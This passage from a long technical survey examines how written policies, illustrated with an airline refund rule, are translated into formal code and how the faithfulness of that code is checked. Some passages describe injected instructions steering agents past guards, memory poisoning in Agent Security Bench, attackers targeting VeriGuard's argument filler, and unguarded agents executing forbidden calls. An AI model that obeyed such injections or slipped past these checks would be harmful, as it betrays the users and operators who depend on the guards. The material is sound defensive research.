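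For a policy, a failure to compile would be less dangerous than a wrong meaning, because whoever deployed the rule would notice. But Rego and Cedar are much simpler than Lean, and most generated policies do compile, so an error caused by the wording would more often produce a working rule with the wrong meaning, as in the "and" example.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) found that paraphrasing changed the accuracy of all seven models they tested. They also made small edits that should change the translation, such as replacing one number in a proof, but the models often restored the original number. Among outputs that clearly contained one number or the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid 95.9% of such edits in one benchmark's proofs. It also undid most edits to the theorems. Two systems built to translate proofs followed the edits more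 often, but less than half the time.

Many of the edited proofs were wrong, so a model would have to correct them to produce valid mathematics. A refund window has no mathematically correct length, but an airline may deliberately depart from a familiar one. If it changes its window from 24 hours to 26, a model that has seen many 24-hour rules might still write 24. None of these studies tested for this error with policies, but a check that only rewords the text would miss it. The airline should also change a number in the prose and see whether the code changes too.

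### Clauses that resist translation

Some clauses have no good formal version, however carefully a model reads them. The MedAgentBench policy allows access to patient data only for patient care. The Cedar version blocks a request if the request has a "purpose" field containing anything other than "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so the rule checks the stated purpose rather than the actual one. An agent that looks up a celebrity's records to satisfy someone's curiosity, or because of an injected instruction, passes if it writes "patient care".

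Translating standards such as "reasonable" or "necessary" into code also changes what they allow. Under the same policy, the agent should retrieve only what it needs, but the Cedar rule forbids only requests for more than 50 records. Mondl and Maisel chose that limit because legitimate requests in the benchmark rarely exceed ten. The rule therefore lets an agent that needs one record fetch 50, and it blocks an agent that has a good reason to fetch 60. If the airline promised refunds after an "unreasonable" delay, its engineers would likewise have to pick a number of hours. The policy's owner should approve that number because it adds a new rule to the policy.

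Other clauses depend on information that the engine doesn't have. Cedar receives the agent's tool calls and whatever facts the surrounding program supplies, but not the meaning of the conversation. Mondl and Maisel therefore left out the clauses that tell the agent to refuse requests unrelated to care, not to help re-identify patients and not to paste full records into an answer. They also omitted a ban on filling in details that the user never gave, such as a dose, because the finished request looks the same whether the user or the agent supplied them. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules.

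When a program cannot observe the fact a policy depends on, it can sometimes check a substitute. For example, one policy requires the user to confirm having reviewed the patient's allergies before an agent prescribes a drug. The program searches the user's messages for words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none" and passes the result to Cedar as a yes or no. The formal rule is exact, but its predicate is true whenever one of these words appears, even if the user wrote "none" in answer to a different question. How to establish such facts is a separate problem from writing the rule.

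The share of clauses that are hard to translate into code varies greatly between documents. Datla and colleagues used a model to judge whether each extracted rule had an objective pass/fail test. It found one for 85.7% of the HIPAA rules and 75.0% of Microsoft's, but only 43.6% of the NIST framework's and 33.3% of the AI Act's. Most of these tests need evidence such as logs or configuration files. Of the 385 distinct rules from the four documents, a guard could test only 45 by examining an AI system's inputs and outputs, and none of the 45 came from the AI Act.

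## Checking that a translation is faithful

A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, can decide whether two formal rules allow exactly the same cases. The AutoCedar experiment could use one because each of its 200 requirements came with a correct policy for comparison. An airline that needs a translation has only prose, which a solver cannot compare with code because the intended meaning exists only in the minds of the people who wrote it.

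*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets to describe the problem. *I* is the set of cases the policy's author intends to allow, and *F* is the set the formal rule allows.

- The formalization is sound if *F* ⊆ *I*, so that it allows only what the author intends.
- It is complete if *I* ⊆ *F*, so that it allows everything the author intends.
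- It is correct if both hold, so that *F* = *I*.

If the text is ambiguous, *I* follows the reading that the author has in mind.

The airline intends to allow three of the refund rule's four basic cases, the ones that meet at least one condition. The "and" version allows only one of them (sound but incomplete), and a version that pays everyone who asks allows all four (complete but unsound). A rule can also be both unsound and incomplete. If the translator drops the cancellation condition and writes 48 hours instead of 24, the airline refuses requests made after 48 hours for flights it cancelled, and refunds other flights when the customer asks 30 hours after booking. Customers will complain about the refusals but not about refunds they shouldn't have received.

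No program can access *I*, so every check on a translation uses a substitute, such as a second translation, a prose description or a person's answers about particular cases.

### Code that compiles but means something else

The compiler is the weakest substitute for checking faithfulness directly. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much it misses when models translate mathematics into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with access to search and the compiler's error messages, translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Of these translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) also scored at least nine out of ten for faithfulness from each of two judge models. Three human reviewers then examined the 67 that compiled but failed this test and, by majority vote, found 54 wrong and 13 faithful.

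One of the wrong translations was of a textbook statement that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. A refund rule could fail in a similar way if the booking system stored a missing booking time as "0 minutes ago". The rule would compile and look right, but it would refund every customer whose booking time was missing.

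Compiler feedback produced many more good translations, but the number of bad ones that compiled grew by a larger factor. Without any tools, 54 of GPT-5.2's translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A pipeline that returns error messages until a policy compiles may likewise turn compile errors into mistranslations that the compiler can't detect.

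Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements. Two newer models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors, although one reviewer, Opus 5.5, was partly reviewing its own work.

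This improvement creates a different problem for whoever reads the warnings. If a share *e* of translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share *f* of the faithful ones and accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones, the share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose a check rejects 10% of faithful translations (*f*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*m*). If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. An employee reviewing rejections in the second case would find about eleven false alarms for every real error, and may stop reading them carefully.

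### Translating back into prose

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe a check developed at Stanford that needs no correct answer for comparison:

1. A model translates the written rule into a formula.
2. In a fresh call, it describes the formula in prose.
3. In another fresh call, it translates that description into a second formula.
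4. A solver looks for a case on which the two formulas differ.

If the solver finds one, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system then repairs that translation, redoes any later ones and checks again, up to three times.

Steps 2 and 3 never use the original rule, so an error in step 1 passes whenever the other two steps work properly. If step 1 wrongly writes "and" in the refund rule, step 2 correctly describes the faulty formula: the airline pays if it cancelled the flight and the customer asked within 24 hours. Step 3 correctly turns this back into "and", and the formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission can survive in this way. The check is useful only to the extent that hard-to-translate rules also cause problems in the later steps.

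The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule. Repair raised this to between 78% and 86%. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed the errors, the figures reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife. But a repair to step 2 or 3 does not change the first formula, which is the one somebody would deploy. Claude traced the error to step 1 in only 25% of its diagnoses of its own traffic translations and 32% for wildlife, so most of its repairs made the formulas match without changing the first one.

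As an independent test, a small language model compared each rule with its back-translation and flagged the pair as "drift" if the two seemed unrelated or contradictory. Across both models and both sets of rules, it flagged about 31% of the results that failed the solver's check and 15% of those that passed, so a failed check is a real warning sign. But because many more results passed than failed, about 57 of the flagged results had passed and only 23 had failed. These numbers are rough because the small model is unreliable on legal text.

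None of the repairs worked for some rules. These rules typically had exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on another quantity, or concepts missing from the vocabulary the researchers had given the model. For example, step 2 sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and step 3 then encoded the opposite of the intended meaning.

A more direct use of the back-translation is to compare it with the original text. Monty, a system for translating assertions about Java programs, uses a model to check that every clause of the original has a counterpart in the back-translation, and the reverse (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*). With the faulty refund rule, this comparison would put "or" next to "and".

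A prose description can still miss a difference between the formal version and the original. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a candidate got a perfect score because it was described as checking that one element "equals" another, as the original intended, but the formal version used a kind of equality that crashes when the element is empty. Monty therefore also runs the program on generated inputs. If two plausible candidates remain, it finds a concrete case on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of correct answers rose from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. In these tests, a program with access to the right answer stood in for the programmer, so a real programmer might help less.

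### Comparing independent translations

Several translators can each work from the original text, which avoids the blind spot of the round trip. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses different models to translate a requirement into a logic for sequences of events. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the sequences the formula allows, and then computes which sequences one formula allows and another forbids. The system judges these examples against the text and returns the results to the models, which revise their formulas until they converge or reach a limit. For the refund rule, a useful example would be a customer who asks four days late about a cancelled flight, since the "or" version allows the refund and the "and" version forbids it.

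Saha and colleagues applied NeuroSTAR to Virginia's driving laws. For 89 of the 106 laws they reviewed, its formula met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Before any revision, four translators agreed in meaning on 86.7% of the requirements in a standard benchmark but on only 25.0% of the laws. The requirements average nine words, while the laws average 273. A company that tests its translators on short, clean sentences may therefore greatly overestimate how well they will agree on its real policies.

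The simplest way to use several translations is to take the most common one. Dai and colleagues show how this can fail, using a small programming task. A function must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 translations by one model, only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so taking the most common translation gives a wrong one.

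Dai and colleagues try to separate such errors by making the model express the rule in two different formal languages. The method first samples ten ordinary translations, right and wrong, and cuts them into fragments. A solver helps build two small languages from these fragments. Both languages can express every sampled translation, but a translation's formulas in one language never have the same structure as its formulas in the other. They call such languages contrapuntal, after counterpoint in music. The model writes ten new translations in each language, and the system accepts a translation only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

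Suppose the samples for the refund rule include both the "or" and the "and" version. One language might have the building blocks "the airline cancelled the flight, or …" and "the airline cancelled the flight, and …", each with a gap for the time limit. The other might have separate blocks for "or", "and", the cancellation and the time limit. The rule takes two blocks in the first language and three in the second, so the model can't copy the structure of its earlier answer.

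The table compares this method with voting and the round trip on two sets of programming tasks. All figures are percentages averaged over three model settings. A translation counts as correct if it allows the outputs of a correct program and rejects at least one wrong output from every faulty program.

| Method | Easier tasks: covered | Easier tasks: accepted translations correct | Harder tasks: covered | Harder tasks: accepted translations correct |
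|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 64.6 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 29.0 |
| Voting | 73.3 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| Two languages | 29.8 | 67.3 | 8.8 | 58.2 |

A task is covered if the method accepts at least one translation. The initial samples contained a correct translation for only 39.2% of the easier tasks and 13.0% of the harder ones, so the other two methods must have accepted wrong translations for many tasks. Using two languages improves accuracy but leaves most tasks uncovered, and some of the improvement may come from covering mainly easier tasks. On the easier set, about a third of the translations it accepted were still wrong.

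When the two languages disagree, the cause may be the original text. One task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word, but doesn't cover the case where the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten translations returned "no" for the empty word, and in the other all ten returned "yes". Ordinary voting would have chosen "yes" and hidden the disagreement. With the refund policy, such a split could reveal that "booking" might mean the first purchase or the latest change.

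### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares redundant translations. It checks what a chatbot tells people about a policy, such as whether a customer can get a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The first component, the policy model creator, runs before deployment. It splits the policy document into passages, and a language model declares variables and writes logical rules for each. If a declaration is malformed, the model gets the error back and repairs it. A program then merges variables with similar meanings and combines the rules. For the refund policy, the main rule might be:

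```
(= refundEligible (or airlineCancelled (<= hoursSinceBooking 24)))
```

To help employees vet the result, the service warns them about contradictory rules and unused variables. It also restates the rules in English using fixed templates instead of a model, which could introduce errors. Employees can write test questions or have a solver generate test cases. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" that links each rule to the sentences that support it and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

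The second component, the answer verifier, runs each time the chatbot answers. By default, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the chatbot concludes from them). A translation's confidence score is the share of models whose translations support it. A solver determines this support, so two translations can be written differently and still agree. If the score is below the threshold, which by default requires all three models to agree, the service returns "translation ambiguous" with two competing readings and a case in which they differ. Otherwise, the solver checks the claims against the rules.

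| Result | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the rules | "You asked after 10 hours, so you can get a refund." |
| Invalid | The rules contradict the claim | "We didn't cancel and you asked after four days, but you can get a refund." |
| Satisfiable | The claim depends on facts that the answer leaves out | "You asked after four days, so you can't get a refund." |
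| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | "You asked two hours before you booked, so you can get a refund." |
| Translation ambiguous | The translators disagree | "You asked a day after your booking changed, so you can get a refund." |

(The fourth example assumes a rule that the time since booking cannot be negative.)

The solver can find mistakes that language models miss. In an example by An and colleagues, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Two Claude models accepted this answer because the ordinary senior price is $35.75. But the park also sells discounted credits, and using some of them lowers the price to about $35.34. The solver found that the chatbot's claim didn't follow from the policy.

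AWS calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If a length-of-service variable is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a translator may turn "2 years" into 2 when the variable counts months. The description should state the unit, the conversion and the phrases that people use. In *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, AWS also warns against having two variables for the same concept, because translators may choose different ones. The airline's description of "hoursSinceBooking" would have to specify whether a later change restarts the clock. That detail determines who gets a refund, but the solver doesn't check it because the description is prose.

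A "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims an extension because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may still return "valid", though it will probably list the fake note as untranslated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service works only in American English, offers no protection against prompt injection, and reports problems without blocking the answer, so it protects only companies that act on its reports.

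### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%, but they don't mean the set inclusion *F* ⊆ *I*. They define soundness as

1 − (incorrect answers that the system calls valid) / (all answers checked)

Their test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. Nobody had vetted the formal policies. The system judged each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

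| | System answered "valid" | System did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A system that never answered "valid" would score 100%, and one that always did would score 67%. The score also rises if fewer of the incoming answers are incorrect, even if the system stays the same.

An and colleagues chose this measure because companies want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. Of the 179 answers that the system classified as valid, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. An attacker would care about the 10 of 558 incorrect answers that passed (1.8%), and would look for more like them.

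The drawback is that the system failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in this test the system detected 14.9% of them.

Three language-model judges, which all had to agree to approve an answer, confirmed 32.4% of the correct answers and wrongly approved 30 incorrect ones. Their soundness of 98.2% looks close to the 99.4% of Amazon's system, but they made three times as many wrong approvals. Amazon's system is the better choice if a wrong approval would do serious harm and staff can handle the answers it doesn't confirm. It might leave too many of those for a busy refund desk.

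Several hours of human vetting improved the translation of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. The share of correct answers that the system confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test had only 18 incorrect answers, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 15%, and the researchers had already used some of the test cases during vetting. One error they found came from an exception in a different part of the document. An early sentence denies refunds to customers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later one allows refunds for customers who were denied boarding. The translation had kept both as absolute rules, so the system returned "impossible", which exposed the conflict.

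The chatbot can also use the results to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. But each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, the system approved an answer to one of 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, while the three language-model judges approved answers to nine.

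### When translators share a misreading

If each of three translators independently misreads a sentence 10% of the time, all three will misread it only once in a thousand cases. But if the wording is misleading, they may all make the same mistake every time. For example, all three could translate "We refund cancelled flights and requests made within 24 hours" with a logical "and", which would require both conditions when the policy means either one, and the confidence score would still be 100%.

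Amazon's results suggest that translators often share errors. With a single translator, 27 of the system's 344 approvals were wrong (7.8%). When three translators had to agree, 10 of 179 were wrong (5.6%). Requiring agreement removed 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 right ones. If the translators' errors were independent, nearly all the wrong approvals should have disappeared. Some of the remaining errors may come from the unvetted formal policies, which all three translators shared. Comparing translations of the chatbot's answer can't reveal a mistake in the policy itself, and a misleading variable description will affect every translator.

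A second judge from another company may add little. In the Lean experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Most of those translations were probably right, so the overlap doesn't prove that the two models share errors, but Zhang and colleagues caution against treating it as independent confirmation.

Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong translations had the same wrong meaning. Writing the translations in two contrapuntal languages instead of one lowered this rate from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder tasks, but only from 25.2% to 21.9% on the easier ones. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong translation, none of the initial samples had been correct. Both languages then consisted of fragments of wrong answers, so a different structure couldn't supply the missing idea.

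### Showing people what a rule permits

The people who wrote the policy know what they meant, but they may not be able to read the code. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) argue in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* that automatic translation faces a dilemma. If the specification is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can compile it without a language model, and if it is ambiguous, there is no correct answer against which to check the model's interpretation. The first claim goes too far, because compilers don't accept even clear English sentences. The second is right unless someone can ask the policy's writers what they meant.

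Asking a language model to explain the code is risky. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Among the reasoning models, Grok 3 produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. A Claude model did so only 36.0% of the time, even though its explanations before and after were very similar. When the reasoning models were given the policy itself and asked to predict whether it would allow particular requests, they were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can explain a policy fluently and still have a poor understanding of what it does.

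Their tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates the answer first and uses a language model only to make it readable:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. It extracts a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes all the resources in those requests.
3. A language model simplifies the pattern.
4. A program counts the strings, up to a fixed length, that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If this similarity is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

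In one example, a musician wants to publish songs from one folder and lyrics from another. The policy uses an easily misread rule that denies access to everything except those files. The exact pattern has over 4,000 characters, while the simplified one fits on one line and matches the same files. Across policies from three cloud providers, the average similarity between simplified and exact patterns was 0.93, but 27 of the 546 simplified patterns for Amazon policies had no meaningful overlap with the exact ones. The threshold catches these failures, but the reviewer then has to read the long pattern.

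The tool can also describe what a new version of a policy allows that the old one didn't, and what it no longer allows. In a user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest sub-task of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%, and 88% of participants preferred it to reading the raw policy. The descriptions cover only which resources a policy opens up, so they wouldn't show a reviewer that the wrong people had gained access.

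The airline could do something similar for its refund rule by showing a manager the four basic cases and the verdict in each. Even a manager who can't read Cedar would notice that a customer who asked after ten hours gets no refund under the "and" version. A longer policy has too many combinations to list, so the airline would need a summary, or a few questions about the cases where candidate translations differ. The policy's writers may not have considered some of those cases, such as a ticket that the customer changed months after buying it. The manager then has to decide what the rule should be before anyone can check whether the code follows it.

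## Where coded rules get their facts

Even after a manager has confirmed that the refund rule means "or" and an engineer has coded it correctly, the engine needs two facts about each case: whether the airline cancelled the flight, and how long after booking the customer asked for the refund. A model can look for both in the customer's email, or a program can look them up.

| Fact | From the customer's email | From the airline's systems |
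|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | A model looks for a statement that it did | The flight's status, which operations staff set |
| Time from booking to request | A model copies the times that the customer mentions | The booking time in the reservation and the time the message arrived |

An email can lead to a false fact because the model misreads it or because the customer wrote something untrue. A better model misreads less, but it can't tell from the sentence "you cancelled my flight" whether the airline did. Records can also be wrong, for example if staff enter the wrong status, but a customer can't change them by rewording an email. Even when the facts come from records, a model may have to recognise that a message asks for a refund. A mistake there would at worst refund an eligible ticket that the customer wanted to keep, and a confirmation screen would prevent that.

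The effect of a false fact depends on the rule. Suppose the model wrongly reports an unmet condition as met 2% of the time, independently for each condition. A customer who meets neither condition then gets a refund 3.96% of the time under the "or" rule, where either error is enough, and 0.04% of the time under the "and" rule, which requires both errors. The "or" rule is the correct one, but it lets a dishonest customer get a refund by deceiving the model about either condition.

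### Splitting reading from reasoning

The policy-as-logic system by Nair and colleagues reads its facts from text:

1. Before deployment, Claude Opus 4.7 translates the policy into a logic program. It also writes a schema, a list of the facts that the program needs.
2. For each query, another model fills in the schema, for example with the route and the weight of each bag. It doesn't see the policy.
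3. A program converts these values into logical statements and adds them to the rules.
4. A solver works out which outcomes are consistent with the rules and the facts.
5. A program turns the outcome into a decision, such as a fee in dollars.

The researchers tested the system on airline fares and baggage fees, income tax, the NBA's salary rules for basketball transactions, and a human-resources (HR) policy for workplace messages. They also had a model rewrite every query in six ways: wordier, paraphrased, with a distraction, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone, and in a frustrated tone. A judge model checked that each rewritten query kept its meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

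| Task | Policy in prompt: original queries | Policy in prompt: rewritten | Policy-as-logic: original queries | Policy-as-logic: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 38 | 27 | 100 | 98 |
| Income tax | 7 | 0 | 31 | 29 |
| NBA | 25 | 22 | 48 | 46 |
| HR | 95 | 94 | 96 | 93 |

On the airline task, the model only has to find the facts in the query, and the solver applies the fee rules. Even Granite-4.1, with 8 billion parameters, went from 1% to 61%. Rewording the queries has little effect because every step after extraction is deterministic, so it can change the decision only by changing an extracted fact.

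The comparison probably makes the system look better than it is. With the policy in the prompt, answers averaged 63 tokens on the airline task and 28 on the tax task, too short to include much written calculation. A model that worked through the fee tables step by step might do considerably better.

The tax results suggest a problem that better reading of the queries wouldn't solve. With the solver, all four models scored 31% overall and had identical scores at each of three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). Models with 8 to 120 billion parameters are very unlikely to misread the same number of queries, so the cause is probably something they shared, such as the coded rules or the schema. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their encoded policies.

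In the airline task, 94 of the 300 queries had more than one valid answer because the total can depend on which bag counts as the free one. The developers had to choose an interpretation, and they sensibly had the solver pick the cheapest option.

### When the fact is a judgement

The solver did not systematically improve scores on the HR policy. Two of the four models scored slightly higher with it and two slightly lower, and all scores were between 93% and 97%. The rules are short, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once the model has classified whether a message shows someone doing this, there is almost nothing left for the solver to compute.

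A ban on messages meant to cause harm would have the same problem, since deciding whether the predicate "the sender intends harm" is true nearly settles whether the ban applies. When calculating a baggage fee, each fact is a small part of the problem and appears explicitly in the query.

Errors that Nair and colleagues report for Granite-4.1 illustrate the difference. On the airline task, the model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as starting in the United States, so the solver charged $2,249 instead of $2,314. On the tax task, it copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the tax by $1,956. On the HR task, it reacted to keywords in a reminder that vaping before meetings violates company policy, and the system classified the reminder as unsafe. A program could catch the first error with a list of airports and the second by checking whether the number appears in the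 query. There is no comparable list for deciding whether a message reports a violation or warns against one.

Even the perfect airline score measures only how well the system reads, because the benchmark treats everything in the query as true. A real airline checks such facts itself, for example by weighing the bag at the counter.

### Verified code, unverified arguments

Formally verifying the rule doesn't solve this problem. In *VeriGuard*, a program verifier proves that the policy code meets a set of formal conditions. At run time, a language model fills in the code's arguments, such as the recipients of an email, from the agent's prompt, its output and any other available context. For the refund rule, the proof could show that the code pays only if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer asked within 24 hours. But if the model records a cancellation because the customer's email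 mentions one, the verified code pays even if the airline never cancelled the flight.

The researchers tested the system on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents that includes prompt injections and false entries in an agent's memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate fell from 51.9% without a defence to zero, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. A simpler guard that used a language model to judge whether each action complied also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

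Much of VeriGuard's advantage over the simpler guard may come from how it responds to a violation. In its best configuration, it reports the violated policy to the agent and lets the agent make a new plan. When it only halted the offending tool call, task completion was 44.6%. The attacks also target agents in general, whereas an attacker who knew about VeriGuard would try to mislead the component that fills in the arguments, which may receive the injected text as part of its context.

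### Small questions joined by code

For policies that depend on the content of a conversation, a model has to read the text, but a program can limit what each reading decides. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, compile a policy into a program with three kinds of parts:

- **Predicates** are narrow classification questions that a small model answers with a label and no explanation.
- **Extractors** are ordinary functions that find an exact value or passage in the input.
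- **Composition code**, written in Python, decides which text each predicate receives and combines the answers into a verdict.

For the 24-hour condition, a predicate could test each message with the question "Does the customer request a refund here?", and an extractor would read the time stamps. The code would then subtract the booking time from the time stamp of the first message with a yes. The model never has to calculate with dates, and a reviewer can see which message it took to be the request.

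The search for such a program begins with one predicate that contains the whole policy. The small model runs the program on labelled examples, and a stronger model traces each wrong verdict to a predicate or to the code and proposes a repair. The repair can split a predicate in two, reword it or replace it with an extractor. Two "adversaries" then write new cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy. One looks for clauses or interactions that the whole program mishandles, and the other tests single predicates. A "teacher" model labels each new case without seeing the intended answer, and the case joins the training set only if its label matches that answer. The search stops after eight rounds, or earlier if accuracy reaches 98%.

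Mazza and Levi, who work at the AI company Plurai, tested this on four tasks. In one, a support agent should hand a conversation to a person exactly when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, and a program decides whether the agent did so. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three columns are for GPT-5.4-nano and include the results of AFlow, an earlier method that also searches for programs. In the fourth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs the programs found with GPT-5.4-nano. In the last, GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model, judges the whole policy at once with extended reasoning.

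| Task | Nano, whole policy | Nano, AFlow | Nano, SCOPE | DeepSeek, SCOPE | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a critic of coaching messages | 60 | 83 | 85 | 78 | 94 |
| Check when an agent escalates | 56 | 86 | 82 | 91 | 89 |
| Validate a research plan | 59 | 75 | 87 | 86 | 89 |
| Find the dashboard tiles a user means | 38 | 68 | 78 | 89 | 82 |

Breaking up the policy brings cheap models close to an expensive one on three of the four tasks, but the auditing task is still clearly harder for them. The test sets have only 71 to 286 cases, so differences of a few points mean little. The adversaries' cases improved results by about four to six points on three tasks and made no difference for escalation.

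Mazza and Levi also ran the dashboard task five times. With the compiled programs, DeepSeek and a Qwen model changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of cases. With the whole policy, GPT-5.5 did so on 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. The small questions may explain this stability, but the settings may too, because the cheaper models ran without reasoning and the expensive ones with it. The researchers report no stability test of the cheaper models on the whole policy.

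Claude Opus 4.8 played the analyst, the adversaries and the teacher, so they may all misread a clause in the same way and pass the error on to the program. Mazza and Levi concede that correctness depends on how the teacher reads the policy. A stable program can also be consistently wrong, because its predicates still draw on the conversation, where a customer may have said something false.

### Taking the facts from records

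In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a system that intercepts each tool call before it runs and treats the call as untrusted data. A program called an adapter takes a snapshot of the application's database and derives the facts from it. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. If an injected note says the customer has approved a payment, the system still checks its own log for the approval.

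The policy, written in Lean, has permit and forbid rules like Cedar's, as well as requirements, which add conditions that must also hold. If *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, the decision is

allow ⇔ (some *p* holds) ∧ (every *r* holds) ∧ (no *f* holds) ∧ (no evaluation error)

A permit could let the airline's assistant use the refund tool. One requirement would contain the two refund conditions, and another would check that the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer. A forbid could block refunds on any ticket under investigation for fraud. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example to require the assistant to look up the booking before it pays the refund.

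The last term in the formula makes the system fail closed, so it denies a request when data is missing or malformed. Suppose the airline refuses refunds to passengers who have boarded, and the boarding record for one flight is missing. If the engine treats a missing fact as false, "not boarded" becomes true and the refund may go through. The logic programs of Nair and colleagues use this kind of default, which helps when a query is incomplete but can be dangerous when the missing fact would have blocked a payment. LeanGuard distinguishes "false" from "unknown", and an unknown fact cannot authorise anything.

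LeanGuard also records an approved call before sending it, so the assistant can't pay a refund twice by retrying a request that timed out. A customer's confirmation covers only the exact action and the records as they stood when the customer confirmed, and the assistant can use it only once.

Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the case satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This protects a real system only if the adapter reports the database accurately, every consequential call passes through LeanGuard, and the Lean policy matches the written one. The last condition depends on human review, because a language model drafted the Lean policies for the experiments and people corrected them.

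### What the guard stopped and what remained

The first experiment used 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer requests, and five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. This count is a minimum because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the agents executed no forbidden calls, because LeanGuard releases only calls that the policy allows.

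A safety judge nevertheless flagged 5.6% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. LeanGuard had allowed all 85 calls behind those remaining flags:

- For 48 calls, the Lean policy has a rule, but LeanGuard and the judge disagreed about the facts. Most of these concerned the customer's consent.
- Another 35 involved behaviour that the Lean policy does not cover, such as transferring a customer to a person too early.
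- The last two only read data.

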